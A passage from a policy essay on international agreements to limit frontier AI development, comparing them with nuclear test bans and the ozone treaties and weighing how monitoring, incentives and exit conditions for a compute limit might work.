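Clinton gave the weapons laboratories stockpile stewardship, a well-funded substitute for nuclear tests. A limit on AI might need a similar substitute, and different substitutes would appeal to different people.

Letting companies run existing models would protect much of their revenue and let customers keep tools they rely on. Barnett favours this for both reasons. Scher warns that it is safe only while nobody has trained a dangerous model.

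Public money for safety research is the closest equivalent to stewardship. It would keep skilled researchers employed and might produce the evidence needed to relax the limit later. It would appeal less to investors, who want better products to sell.

Countries without leading AI companies would want a share of the benefits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons kept access to nuclear power. Hatz describes a similar proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Critics say such clubs can entrench the advantage of their richest members.

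China might make the same complaint about a freeze. Several of the works Hatz reviews cite the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning. It was an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead in AI at about seven months. A limit that let each country keep its existing models would preserve some of that lead, although Chinese companies that had not yet reached the limit could still catch up to it.

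An agreement would have to win over several groups at once:

- company executives and investors, who would lose expected growth
- researchers, whose most ambitious work might become illegal
- chip makers and cloud providers, who would supply much of the monitoring data
- military and intelligence agencies, which would fear both foreign inspectors and foreign cheating
- legislators, including two-thirds of the US Senate if the agreement were a treaty
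- the Chinese leadership, which would need to see more than a way to keep China second

Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Barnett still expects companies to lobby against restraint, as they have against existing attempts to regulate them. A company might welcome a limit that applied to every company but oppose any law that affected it first.

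Expert support may not be enough to get a limit accepted. Stockpile stewardship helped the US weapons laboratories accept a test ban, but the Senate still rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. McNamara adds that AI experts have closer commercial ties than the nuclear scientists who worked on government programmes, which could make the AI experts' assurances less convincing.

Any of these bargains could also preserve the forbidden capability. Stewardship preserved the ability to design and test weapons, and an AI version would preserve the data centres, research teams and models needed to resume development. It could also let forbidden work continue, because a laboratory that ran models for safety research could use them to find better training methods. AI researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments, whereas weapons designers could not rely on a radically new warhead without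 a full test.

That readiness might still be necessary to get an agreement. A government that could never resume would be reluctant to stop, especially if it feared that a rival was cheating. Monitoring the subsidised research would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also expose more secrets.

### Would a partial limit lead to a full one?

The 1963 treaty ended most fallout, but it also eased public pressure and did not create the means to verify a full ban. A full ban took another 33 years. International action on the ozone layer was much faster. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed its members to research but required no emissions cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later.

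A first step on AI would be more likely to lead to a stricter limit if it set up monitoring and left the main danger visible. Daley's system of declared training runs would do both, because it would give the two governments practice in checking each other and nobody could mistake it for an end to dangerous development. McNamara suggests that one power could begin with a voluntary safety measure and press the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is most likely to try, but its example might not persuade the United States or China, which are well ahead of it in AI.

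The two governments took a smaller step in September 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The talks could lead the two countries to exchange the information Barnett recommends sharing, such as the locations of large data centres and the abilities of unreleased models, but they do not oblige either country to reveal it.

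On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could become a first layer of monitoring if they get real access. Otherwise, like the 1963 treaty, the accord could ease public concern without making a stricter limit easier to verify, while lacking that treaty's clear benefit.

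### How a limit would end

Governments may be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it could end. Finke examined the exit rules of major arms and environmental treaties. These rules mostly explain how a dissatisfied member can leave, and Finke found none that specified when the treaty would have achieved its purpose.

He looks for conditions that would show when a compute limit could safely rise. The conditions that are easiest to check tend to be the least informative about the danger. A long period without AI accidents, for example, would be weak evidence that more powerful models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not accept its verdict.

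Finke therefore proposes to set the limit first and the exit conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

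An agreement that expired after five years unless extended would be easier to sign, but it would favour whoever wanted to resume development, because a member could block the exit conditions and then refuse an extension. Developers could also spend the last year preparing for the limit to expire. Better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute limit long before then. At the commonly cited rate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, the same amount of compute would go 243 times as far after five years (3⁵).

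The four-month notice period is based on the fastest known construction of a major AI data centre. Finke wants members to have time to respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The notice period gives less protection against a member that leaves, because that country would already have data centres running existing models and might be able to start a large training run as soon as the notice expired.

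Barnett is more worried that governments will wait too long to impose any limit. He lists 15 developments that could stop them from restraining AI and judges how reversible each one is. Three of the four he considers reversible are political: company influence, refusal to accept inspections and weak enforcement. The five he considers almost impossible to reverse include better algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model. If he is right, governments could agree on a limit too late to enforce it.

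He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, which makes his warning hard to test. But most of the measures he recommends now would not commit a government to a halt. They include tracking advanced chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures would help enforce either a threshold ban or a total ban.

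The same irreversibility affects how governments should lift a limit. If they raised a compute limit too far and a company trained a dangerous model, they could lower the limit again but could not be sure that every copy of the model was gone. That is a reason to raise a limit in small steps and to require stronger evidence for each increase than for keeping the limit unchanged.
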